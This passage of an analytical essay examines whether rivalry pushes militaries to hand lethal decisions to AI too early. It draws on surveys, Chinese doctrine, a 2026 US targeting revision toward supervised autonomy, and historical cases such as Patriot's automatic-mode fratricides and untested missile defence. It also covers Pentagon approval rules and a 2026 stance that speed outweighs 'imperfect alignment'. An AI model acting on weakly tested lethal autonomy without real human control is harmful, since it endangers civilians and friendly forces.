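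The two motives should lead to different kinds of automation. A government that mainly wants to protect its troops would automate dangerous jobs, such as flying over air defences or clearing mines, but would gain little from automating a headquarters far behind the front. The military uses Maven largely in headquarters, so protecting American troops is probably not the main reason for it. Rivalry could be the reason, but so could a shortage of analysts. Joseph Votel, a retired general who ran American operations in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose, in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, that his command collected far more information than its analysts could process. It was fighting terrorist groups at the time, so it would have wanted such software even without a rivalry with China or Russia.

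For drones and ground robots, the desire to save soldiers is harder to separate from the desire to keep up with a rival. Ukrainian commanders want machines to replace soldiers because they have too few, partly because Russia has more. A government that feared a rival could also justify a new weapon to the public as a way to save its own soldiers, which is usually the more popular argument.

### What surveys add

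Americans have tended to oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters ask about them in the abstract. In the political scientist Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55 percent were opposed. Michael Horowitz tested how firm such opposition is in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), using two experiments that randomly gave people different versions of a scenario. People who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. People were also much more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American forces.

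This is some of the most direct evidence that a rival's progress changes people's minds, and it suggests that public opinion would do little to stop a frightened government. It also supports Schneider and Macdonald, since the safety of troops had a strong independent effect. But developing a weapon is a smaller step than removing human approval from one already in service. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, who knew little about how such weapons fail and would not have to operate them.

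People who depend on a weapon seem harder to persuade. Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed American soldiers and airmen who direct air strikes from the ground. These troops strongly preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to remotely piloted drones, especially when friendly troops were in danger. A person controlled the aircraft in both cases, so they were not only worried about software. Many wanted a pilot who shared some of the risk and could see what was happening.

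Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed senior officers at American war colleges about AI. Human supervision made them more inclined to trust it, but they did not always need to trust AI to support adopting it. Some officers evidently would not delay a system they doubted.

In the laboratory race by Fernández Domingos and Han, an unsafe move by the opponent would raise a player's chance of making one from, say, 40 percent to about 55 percent. Rules, lawyers and superiors restrain officers, so their response could be weaker, but they would also be responding to a real enemy.

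### China's theory and its obstacles

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have been closer to the pattern Adamsky found in the Soviet Union, where theory came ahead of equipment. The Chinese government declared in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligentized" warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers use the word for war in which AI is built into sensing, planning, command and weapons, as computer networks were in the previous stage. Some have predicted that combat will become too fast for people to direct, so they will have to leave many decisions to machines.

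China has backed its theory with purchases. In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported on nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to private companies and universities as well as state arms manufacturers. China displayed large unmanned aircraft, submarines and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and RUSI includes China among the countries whose militaries use AI in targeting tasks. This evidence doesn't show how many decisions Chinese officers hand over to AI, though American officers sometimes speak as if that were known. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China and other adversaries aim to replace humans. He described a weapon that would fire automatically at movement but did not name a system.

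Chinese specialists are often less confident. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown centre, reviewed 64 Chinese-language journal articles from 2016 to 2022. The writers worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, networks that an enemy could disrupt, and the difficulty of testing AI well enough to trust it. AI systems developed since then may have eased some of these problems, but they have not solved all of them, judging by how well decoys worked in the Gobi Desert exercises.

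For about a decade, the PLA's newspapers have used the slogan "five incapables" to criticise commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have had the chance to learn these skills in combat. The slogan is partly meant to make people train harder, so it is not a reliable measure of officers' ability, but it does suggest that Chinese leaders see a problem that AI might help to solve.

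### Does central control favour the machine?

The PLA serves the Communist Party, which has built supervision into the chain of command. Commanders share authority with political officers, and Party committees make important decisions collectively. The Party's distrust extends to the top of the military, where it expelled nine senior officers in October 2025, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

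One argument is that such a command system will resist delegating decisions to AI. A Party committee that does not let a colonel act alone has little reason to let a drone do so, especially when nobody can fully explain the drone's software. If a machine attacked the wrong ship during a crisis, the Party would have lost control of a decision that could start a war, and its leaders could not blame a disloyal officer.

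The opposite argument is that distrust of subordinates makes machines attractive. A drone does not take bribes, panic, defect or form a faction, and a central office can write the rules that thousands of drones follow. France imposed methodical battle, a tightly scheduled way of fighting, because its officers doubted their conscripts, and a machine that kept to the timetable would have suited them. Software that recommends plans could also make up for a commander's poor planning.

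Both arguments can be true if they apply to different kinds of decision. Central leaders gain from software that shows them the whole battlefield and sends instructions to lower commanders, because it moves decisions upwards. They also give up little control by releasing weapons that follow narrow rules in a fixed area. They have most to fear from a system that interprets a vague order while far from headquarters and out of contact. China is therefore likely to use AI first in headquarters and in tightly scripted weapons. This is an inference from how the Party controls its army, and there is no public record of Chinese operations to test it against.

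Officers in headquarters who cannot judge a situation themselves also cannot tell when the software is wrong. They would keep the formal right to decide, but in practice they would follow the software. Political punishment could make this worse if officers thought it safer to follow the approved software than to overrule it and be wrong.

Russia provides a partial test. Its army is also highly centralised, yet it has used the V2U drone. Central control evidently does not prevent this kind of delegation when a government is at war and tolerates civilian deaths. Ukraine's forces give small units far more freedom, and they have moved towards autonomy too. This suggests that jamming has mattered more than command style for drones at the front.

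### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint Publication 3-60 is the American military's shared doctrine for choosing and attacking targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, staff should positively identify the target, weigh expected civilian harm against military necessity and complete a legal review before a commander approves a strike. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 but did not announce or release it, so the 2018 edition is still the only public one.

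Bloomberg reported on the new text on 25 June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes its central phrase, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person starts each attack today, but the new text describes a form of supervised autonomy, in which software would start the attack and a person would watch and could step in.

Wondrasek treats this as a change that has already happened. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, summarizes the same reporting in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). Its summary describes a possible future transition and adds that humans initiate the action under the current rules. This fits the quoted words better, since Wondrasek also presents them as an evolution from today's systems. Sputnik's milder description is also more believable because the agency has an interest in making American policy look reckless. The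 doctrine therefore appears to prepare officers for supervised autonomy without yet ordering them to use it.

According to Sputnik's summary of the revision, the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI may require the American military to start using fully autonomous systems. If this summary is accurate, the Pentagon has written the argument about competitive pressure into the guidance it teaches its officers. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff instead attributed the revision to years of study and lessons from a range of situations. Both explanations could be true, because officers may have spent those years studying what their rivals were doing.

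The drafters also warned that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and cautioned against relying too heavily on its output without human oversight, although Wondrasek notes that they supplied no ethical guidelines. Commanders can depart from doctrine, so neither the warnings nor the new category of system determines what a unit will do. But doctrine does affect what schools teach and what planners consider normal. An officer who proposed letting AI start an attack would have had to defend an unusual idea in 2025, but could cite the manual by late 2026.

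### How cautious commanders are

American leaders publicly insist that people remain in charge. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* similarly points out that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision.

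Some of this caution shows in how forces use their weapons. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing their link, but operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive, according to Just Security. When Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, the drones could steer themselves without a signal, but people still selected the final targets on their screens. Just Security adds that such limits often reflect weaknesses in the technology, so commanders may relax them as it improves.

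The statements also leave room for a good deal of delegation. A commander can make every final decision and still depend on software to decide which targets to consider, in what order and on what evidence. Allied governments are no more precise. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which could cover anything from approving each shot to approving a mission.

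Military caution about AI has also faded faster than one experienced officer expected. In February 2024 Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, predicted that the military would need five years to feel comfortable with AI that recommends weapons or the order in which to attack targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, is Just The Beginning* (2024). Two years later, American forces used Maven with the language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the question was how fast to "run with scissors", and that the current approach was to sprint.

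Shanahan also expected that if an automated system made a terrible mistake, "people will not use it for a long time." The war has not tested this prediction. An American strike at the start of the campaign hit an Iranian school and killed about 120 children, but Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a distinct AI error. By the end of April, the Pentagon had decided to give Maven a stable budget and had approved the new doctrine.

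## Past weapons fielded under pressure before they were ready

Nobody yet knows whether American forces adopted AI targeting too quickly. Older weapons have fuller records, which show what trials had found before they entered service, who objected and what happened next. British tanks, American missile defences, early radar and armed robots all reached armed forces with known faults, and the results varied widely.

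### British tanks between the wars

Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that a new way of fighting is most likely to weaken an army when its commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers who doubt they can do their job are drawn to proposals that promise much more for much less. They read weak evidence generously, hurry the trials and pay for the new weapon by cutting older ones. If the new weapon performs poorly, the army has little to fall back on. Kuo, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, published the argument in 2022 as *Dangerous Changes*.

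The main example is the British army after the First World War. It had to police the empire at its largest while shrinking from 3.5 million men to 350,000 in about two years. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed forces to assume that no great war would come for ten years, and it dropped that assumption only in 1932. J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, two officers who wrote about tanks, proposed fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks as a solution. They claimed these formations could win a European war, put down rebellions and even disperse rioters, with little help from infantry or artillery. Fuller thought one remodelled division would be worth at least four ordinary ones.

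Britain's trials of mechanised forces went badly. In 1927 an experimental force failed to take a piece of high ground because an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, with reinforcements, fought the tanks and a cavalry brigade to a standstill. In 1934 a mobile force had three days to break through an infantry division without tanks, and lost after the defenders blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. Officers warned that tanks needed artillery to suppress anti-tank guns and broke down even on short trips. Liddell Hart replied that the umpires overrated the guns because the flags that represented them were "cheap to provide and easy to wave". The Royal Tank Corps blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. The last armoured division Britain designed before the war had one infantry battalion, whereas four later became standard.

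From March 1941 to June 1942, British forces in North Africa usually had more tanks, guns and infantry than the Germans but repeatedly lost to them. German units lured British tanks onto anti-tank guns, as the critics had feared, and the British artillery had no standard way of supporting fast tanks. The army then went back to the methods of 1918. At the second battle of El Alamein, in autumn 1942, infantry advanced behind an artillery barrage with tanks in support. The British commander, Bernard Montgomery, had predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and 13,000 casualties, and the battle lasted 12 days with 13,110 casualties.

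This is good evidence that the trials gave warning and the army ignored it, but weaker evidence that the mismatch was the reason, because only one of the two armies Kuo studied had that mismatch. The other, Germany's, gave its tanks closer support and dropped two radical plans after a crisis and several exercises exposed their flaws. Montgomery also had new American tanks, so the older methods were not the only cause of the recovery. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* instead attributes inflated promises to competition between armed services and to programme managers who exaggerate to win funding, which could happen even when budgets are growing.

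The pressure behind the original choice came from scarcity and had little to do with foreign rivalry. The army settled on tank-heavy brigades around 1930, when the government still expected no major war. If Kuo is right, Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, runs more of this risk today than the United States, where the Pentagon is asking for far more money for autonomy.

### An American missile defence that skipped its tests

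The United States built the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) to destroy long-range missiles in space. After satellites and radars have tracked an incoming missile, crews launch an interceptor from Alaska or California. The interceptor releases a "kill vehicle", which uses its own sensors to make the final choice between the warhead and any decoys, then rams its target at a combined speed of about 10 km per second.

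In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld reported that the United States had underestimated the missile threat, and Congress responded in 1999 with a law committing the country to a national missile defence. The first successful interception came that year, but according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, data from the test range had guided the interceptor close to its target. Two of the first three attempts failed. In August 2000 the Pentagon's test office concluded that the results justified further development but not deployment. President Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

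President Bush ordered the Pentagon in December 2002 to field the system by 2004. In a test that month, the kill vehicle had failed to separate from its booster. To speed deployment, Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, exempted the missile agency from the usual procurement and testing rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon skips tests on key component of U.S.-based missile defense system* (2016).

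The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the plan in early 2004. *Missile Defense* (2004) found that no component due for fielding that September had been flight-tested in the form crews would use. The Missile Defense Agency did not plan to use a critical radar in flight tests before the deadline. None of the agency's planned tests up to September 2007 would include certain countermeasures that the test office thought an enemy could easily build.

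Outside critics also objected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* called for a halt until realistic tests were done. American law lets a major weapons programme produce only a few weapons before the Pentagon's test director has reported on whether they work. In *What are the Prospects, What are the Costs?*, one critic accused the agency of evading this law by calling its interceptors "fielded" test assets rather than "deployed" weapons. The government declared the system usable on 30 September 2004, when only five interceptors were in place (Grego 2014, *The U.S. National Missile Defense System Turns 10*).

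The rush produced hardware sooner, but by the end of 2005 the wider missile defence programme had delivered 10 fewer GMD interceptors than planned and exceeded its $6.7 billion budget goal by about $1 billion. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that the Missile Defense Agency could not estimate how well the system would perform, because it had never completed a full test with representative equipment. The agency's own audits had found unclear design requirements and poorly controlled changes. GAO blamed the pressure to meet the deadline, which had led managers to design, test, build and field the system all at once.

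The system still had problems in 2016, by which time it had cost more than $40 billion and its interceptors had missed in about half of their carefully scripted tests. GAO concluded that the testing was still "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists." A hit in May 2017 was only the second success in five attempts since 2010, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* (2018). The Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups* notes that 20 of the 44 interceptors then in service still carried an early kill vehicle with a poor test record. Defense One (2026) reports that the replacement interceptor was running 18 months late in April 2026 and should enter service by 2030.

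A weapon that misses half the time can still be worth having. If crews fired four interceptors at one warhead and each had an independent 50 percent chance of hitting it, at least one would hit about 94 percent of the time. But interceptors with the same design fault could all miss together, and scripted tests without realistic decoys reveal little about how likely that is. A president who knew this but feared an attack might still have preferred a doubtful defence to none, even though the system did not meet the standard that the test office had written down in 2000.

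Fear of a foreign enemy was part of the cause, since the stated aim was to stop missiles that North Korea might one day deploy. Domestic politics may also have mattered, because the declaration came about a month before a presidential election, though the audits do not cover that motive. No country has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the only cost of the haste so far has been financial.

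### Patriot and the aircraft it shot down

Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is the closest of these cases to delegating decisions to AI. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it, which is a form of supervised autonomy. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later studied its accidents, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the army came to trust automatic mode too much.

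Patriot's engineers had taken its automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Early studies found that the logic handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to control each step of the defence, so crews switched to automatic. Some reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army came home confident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation and urged the officials who developed the system and its training to be cautious, without success. The army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

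During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile homing in on its radar. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had checked the target. Days later, radio interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. Because the battalion's units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found an American F-18 instead and destroyed it. The accidents killed three aviators and made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

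In theory, a person could have stopped both shots. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. The two explanations are compatible, because Hawley also complains that serious evaluation usually comes too late to change the design.

The army needed an automatic mode because of Iraq's missiles, but it cut training in the twelve years that followed, when it had plenty of time to act on the warning. Overconfidence after an apparent success explains those cuts better than competitive pressure does. Premature delegation can therefore happen slowly and without a close rival.

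After the second accident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even to defend themselves. This caution was also risky. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

### Why Britain's imperfect radar worked

Britain's early radar is a strong argument for fielding a system before it is good. In February 1935, the physicist Robert Watson-Watt and his colleagues showed that they could detect a bomber by the radio waves it reflected. Germany was rearming, and its aircraft would soon be able to bomb London. Watson-Watt believed that the best equipment would never arrive and the second best would arrive too late, so the engineers built Chain Home, a line of coastal stations that used long radio waves and components they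 already understood. About 20 stations were working when war began in September 1939.

The Chain Home radars faced only out to sea. They missed low-flying aircraft and gave poor estimates of how many aircraft were coming and how high they were. The Royal Air Force (RAF) knew this and compensated for these weaknesses. Volunteers with binoculars tracked aircraft once they had crossed the coast, and staff compared reports from several stations before passing them on. Pilots and controllers had practised interceptions since 1936, before most of the stations existed.

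Tests also influenced the decision to build. A radar trial in September 1936 went badly, and the government approved the full chain only in August 1937, after better results that spring. Most of the opposition was about priorities. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted more effort put into detecting the heat of aircraft engines and into aerial mines hung from parachutes.

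The system still made a mistake much like Patriot's. On 6 September 1939 false reports of a raid sent British fighters into the air, where Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed a pilot. The RAF then hurried to fit its aircraft with equipment that identified them to radar operators as friendly. When the Luftwaffe attacked in strength in the summer of 1940, crews had practised for months, and radar gave the outnumbered British fighters enough warning to meet the raids.

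Rivalry was clearly the main cause of the haste, and in this case it had a good result. The radar made no decisions, so its errors passed through several people who could catch them. Failures also came early and did little harm compared with what the system later prevented.

### Armed robots that stayed behind sandbags

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Each was a bomb-disposal robot with a light machine gun on top. It fired only when an operator up to half a mile away identified a target on video and pressed a button, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The army needed such robots because gunshots were wounding many American soldiers and a robot could go round a corner ahead of them. It wanted 80 more.

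Senior army leaders worried about safety and would not let armed robots in Iraq go on combat missions, according to National Defense's *Armed Robots Sidelined in Iraqi Fight*. Soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and *Gun-Toting Robots* gives "involuntary movements" as one of the reasons. Kevin Fahey, the army official responsible for ground equipment, said that a gun had moved when nobody intended it to, though no robot had fired improperly. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters* wrongly reported that the army had recalled the robots, and said that the incident might have set the programme back 10 to 20 years. The manufacturer and the army's programme manager said that the robots were still in Iraq, according to *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008).

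Robert Quinn, who ran the manufacturer's robot business, asked why anyone would buy a mobile weapon that could not move, when a gun on a tripod would do. He also said autonomous weapons could fall into a trap. The army had not worked out tactics for the robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with, but the 80 extra robots never arrived.

Caution was not the only reason leaders held the robot back. Critics pointed out that a child could disable it by throwing a blanket over it, so leaders were not giving up much. The army also had no reason to fear falling behind Iraqi insurgents in armed robots.

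### When pressure beats caution

| Case | Threat at the time | Results of trials before use | Who had doubts | Was rivalry the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British tanks | Distant until the mid-1930s | Repeated failures | Officers who could not stop the programme | Hardly; scarcity was |
| GMD | Feared for the future | Two failures in three attempts by 2000 | The test office, until leaders waived its rules | Partly |
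| Patriot's automatic mode | Real in 1991 and 2003 | Known trouble with ambiguous targets | A researcher without authority | For the mode, but not for the thin training |
| British radar | Severe and close | Poor in 1936, better in 1937 | Scientists with other priorities | Yes |
| Armed robots | Daily casualties | Unintended movement of the gun | Commanders who controlled their use | No |

The severity of the threat does not explain why some of these programs turned out well and others badly. Britain faced the greatest danger of any country in these cases when it built radar, yet it delayed the full chain of stations after a bad trial. The United States waived its testing rules for the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system while the missiles it feared were still hypothetical.

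Authority seems to matter more than evidence. The commanders who distrusted the robots could leave them behind sandbags, but Hawley could only write a paper, and the Pentagon's test office lost its power over GMD once political leaders lifted the rules. The GMD case fits Posen's view that civilians who feel threatened will overrule the experts. These cases also suggest that the rank of the people who doubt an AI weapon may be a better predictor of whether it is used than the quality of their evidence.

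When and where a weapon fails also matters. A robot that swung its gun the wrong way would have immediately endangered the soldiers beside it. If GMD fails, the country will find out during a nuclear attack, perhaps decades after the officials who approved it have retired. British tank enthusiasts could explain away a defeat in an exercise but not in a battle. Pressure is therefore most likely to override caution when a weapon will rarely face a real enemy, or when other people will suffer from its mistakes, as with drones that attack trucks in occupied towns.

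Militaries can also wait more easily when they have a usable alternative. Soldiers in Iraq could do without the robots, but people can't shoot down a ballistic missile manually.

### How far five cases can carry the argument

Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. The armed robots differ from GMD in who had doubts, how soon failures would appear and what alternatives were available, so nobody can tell which difference was decisive. The cases also don't show how often haste goes wrong, because people remember disasters and forget weapons that entered service with minor faults and then improved. Adding nuclear false alarms would not correct this bias, because they are near-disasters too.

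Scholars of innovation may have made the opposite mistake. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and found none. Kuo cites a review by the political scientist Adam Grissom, who found that researchers tend to count a change as an innovation only if it makes an army more effective. If the definition excludes failures, their absence from such studies does not show that they are rare.

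More fundamentally, most of these weapons did not take decisions away from people. British tank brigades delegated no decisions to machines, radar only gave its users information, and a human operator fired the robots' weapons. People give the order to launch GMD interceptors. Only Patriot's automatic mode let a machine decide whether to fire, and rivalry only partly explains that case. The history is therefore much stronger evidence that armed forces field unready weapons than that a rival makes them hand over decisions too early.

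Software changes the comparison with past weapons because armies can correct it after fielding, often within days. This strengthens the case for early use where crews see many results and report them quickly, as British radar operators did. Ukraine's drone makers, who keep retraining their software, are in a similar position. Faster correction might also have saved the armed robots, if the fault was in their code.

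Updates help less with GMD because its kill vehicles sit in silos and fly only in rare, expensive tests. The same is true of AI that advises leaders in a crisis, because real crises are too rare to show whether an update has improved its advice.

An update would not have rescued the British tank brigades either, because their army had lost the habit of using infantry, artillery and tanks together. Recovering it took about two months of retraining, after more than a year of defeats. Similarly, an army that stopped training analysts because software proposed its targets could not replace the missing analysts by reinstalling an earlier version of the software.

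Patriot is the most useful precedent because the army revised its software many times. Hawley reports that in trials of upgraded versions, long after 2003, crews still made the same kinds of mistake when something unexpected happened. By then the army had taught them to question the machine, but had barely lengthened their training and still moved them to other jobs before they became expert. Each update can also change how a system behaves, so a crew may have to learn again when to distrust it. Expecting to fix a system later may even encourage militaries to field it early, much as a small gain in safety does in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

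## Testing and approval rules under pressure to move fast

American leaders exempted a missile defence system from the usual testing rules so that they could field it by 2004. The Pentagon now has separate rules for autonomous weapons, which it last rewrote in 2023. Since 2025 the officials in charge of those rules have also been demanding more speed.

### How the United States approves an autonomous weapon

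Project Whiplash is an American effort to build armed jet skis that steer themselves. Just Security mentions it as a project that could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. Suppose the US Navy wanted a craft like this to patrol a strait and attack enemy speedboats without an operator choosing each one. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, officials would start by asking whether it needed a senior review at all, because several kinds of weapon are exempt:

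- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act only on equipment

The exemptions for defence apply only to weapons that attack equipment, not people. A jet ski that sought out and attacked speedboats would need the full review, but it could be exempt if it only protected an uncrewed supply ship from robot boats while an operator watched.

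Three officials decide whether formal development can begin: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must confirm that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area. The navy might have to explain how the craft would tell an attack boat from a fishing boat, and what it would do if a current carried it out of the strait. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

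During development, engineers verify that the system matches its specification and validate that it does the job its users need. Testers look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", or things the weapon does that nobody designed, and check that programmers can correct its software quickly. The complete system then goes through operational testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of new weapons. The director oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the test plans for the largest programmes and for others under the office's oversight.

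Before the navy could field the craft, the policy chief and the vice chairman would review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. This review requires more than a plan. Testers must have measured how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures, and trained operators must understand it and know how to switch it off. Lawyers must have finished checking it against domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

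The weapon has to go through both reviews again if a later change to the software, the targets or the surroundings takes it substantially beyond what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". If programmers retrained the craft every two weeks, each of the 26 updates might look minor even if the craft behaved very differently by the end of the year.

Officials need "sufficient confidence" that failures will be rare and limited, but the directive sets no maximum error rate.

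In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of one of the officials who conduct them. The requirements for testing and legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so they would still formally apply, but no senior official would have to confirm that they had been met.

Congress has made it harder for the Pentagon to issue waivers quietly. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy act, the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must name the weapon, give the reason and say how long the waiver will last. Earlier acts require the Pentagon to brief Congress after any change to the directive and to report yearly on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These rules give Congress no veto, and a weapon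 could be used in combat before the notice arrives.

### Fewer testers and faster deadlines

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff, saying much of its work was redundant. Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for fiscal year 2027. The armed services run most trials themselves, so testing will continue, but fewer people outside the services will be able to review test plans and object that they are too easy. If the budget fell by two thirds while the number of autonomous weapons it oversees doubled, the office would have a sixth as much money per weapon.

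On 9 January 2026, Hegseth set out new priorities in an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense (Department of War, 2026). In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

A defense secretary is telling officials to tolerate more misbehaviour from AI because they are in a race. Governments rarely put this in writing, and it comes close to a policy of premature delegation. But the instruction applies to everything from office chatbots to Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It does not show that anyone has fielded a particular weapon too early.

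The strategy also changes officials' powers and incentives. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracts, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Managers of the main projects report every month on how fast they deploy, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The strategy requires no measure of how often systems make mistakes, so a manager who paused a popular system to investigate a fault could lose funding.

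The directive on autonomous weapons is a policy, not a statute, and it is unclear whether the board could waive parts of it. The board cannot waive the law that delays full production of major weapons until the test director has reported, but that law mainly covers programmes worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. SpektreWorks' contract for a copy of the Shahed drone is worth only $30 million. Legal protection against skipped tests is therefore weakest for the cheap drones that spread fastest.

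Congress has set a slower timetable for checking AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing them and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then, the Pentagon may have gone through several replacements for a model it deployed in early 2026. The requirement also leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year, which could include some of the most powerful.

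### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's AI contracts. A supplier that accepts these terms cannot forbid any lawful use of its AI, including use in autonomous weapons, which American law and policy allow.

The dispute with Anthropic escalated in February 2026. The company was willing to supply its model Claude for military work but would not lift its ban on using it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

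The government has a reasonable argument that voters can remove a president but not a software company, and that it would be dangerous to depend on a supplier that could withdraw its product during a war. The White House addressed this concern in its June memorandum, which orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

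Anthropic argues that a developer may know better than the buyer how its model fails, which matters more when the buyer has halved its test office. But a contract is a poor substitute for testing, because Anthropic's exclusion would have ruled out thoroughly tested autonomous weapons as well as untested ones, and would have bound only one supplier. An autonomous weapon that used Claude would still need approval under the directive, so the exclusion matters most if the government weakens its own reviews.

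### The missing rewrite

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and called for annual reviews after that. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing it.

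The memorandum could support either looser or stricter rules. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires rigorous testing and AI that stays reliable outside the conditions it was designed for. Agencies had until 3 October to propose standard test methods, and must plan a test range for AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The title is fair about the memorandum's general direction, but the memorandum puts much more weight on testing than the January strategy does.

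Small changes of wording in the new directive could affect which weapons need senior review. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to explain how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets. If "any armoured vehicle in this valley" were narrow enough, a drone that searched the valley and chose its own targets would be classed as semi-autonomous and would no longer need the senior reviews.

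Hegseth can also speed up approval of some weapons without changing the directive. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on an effort to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would fall under the exemption for supervised defence anyway.

### What Congress might write into law

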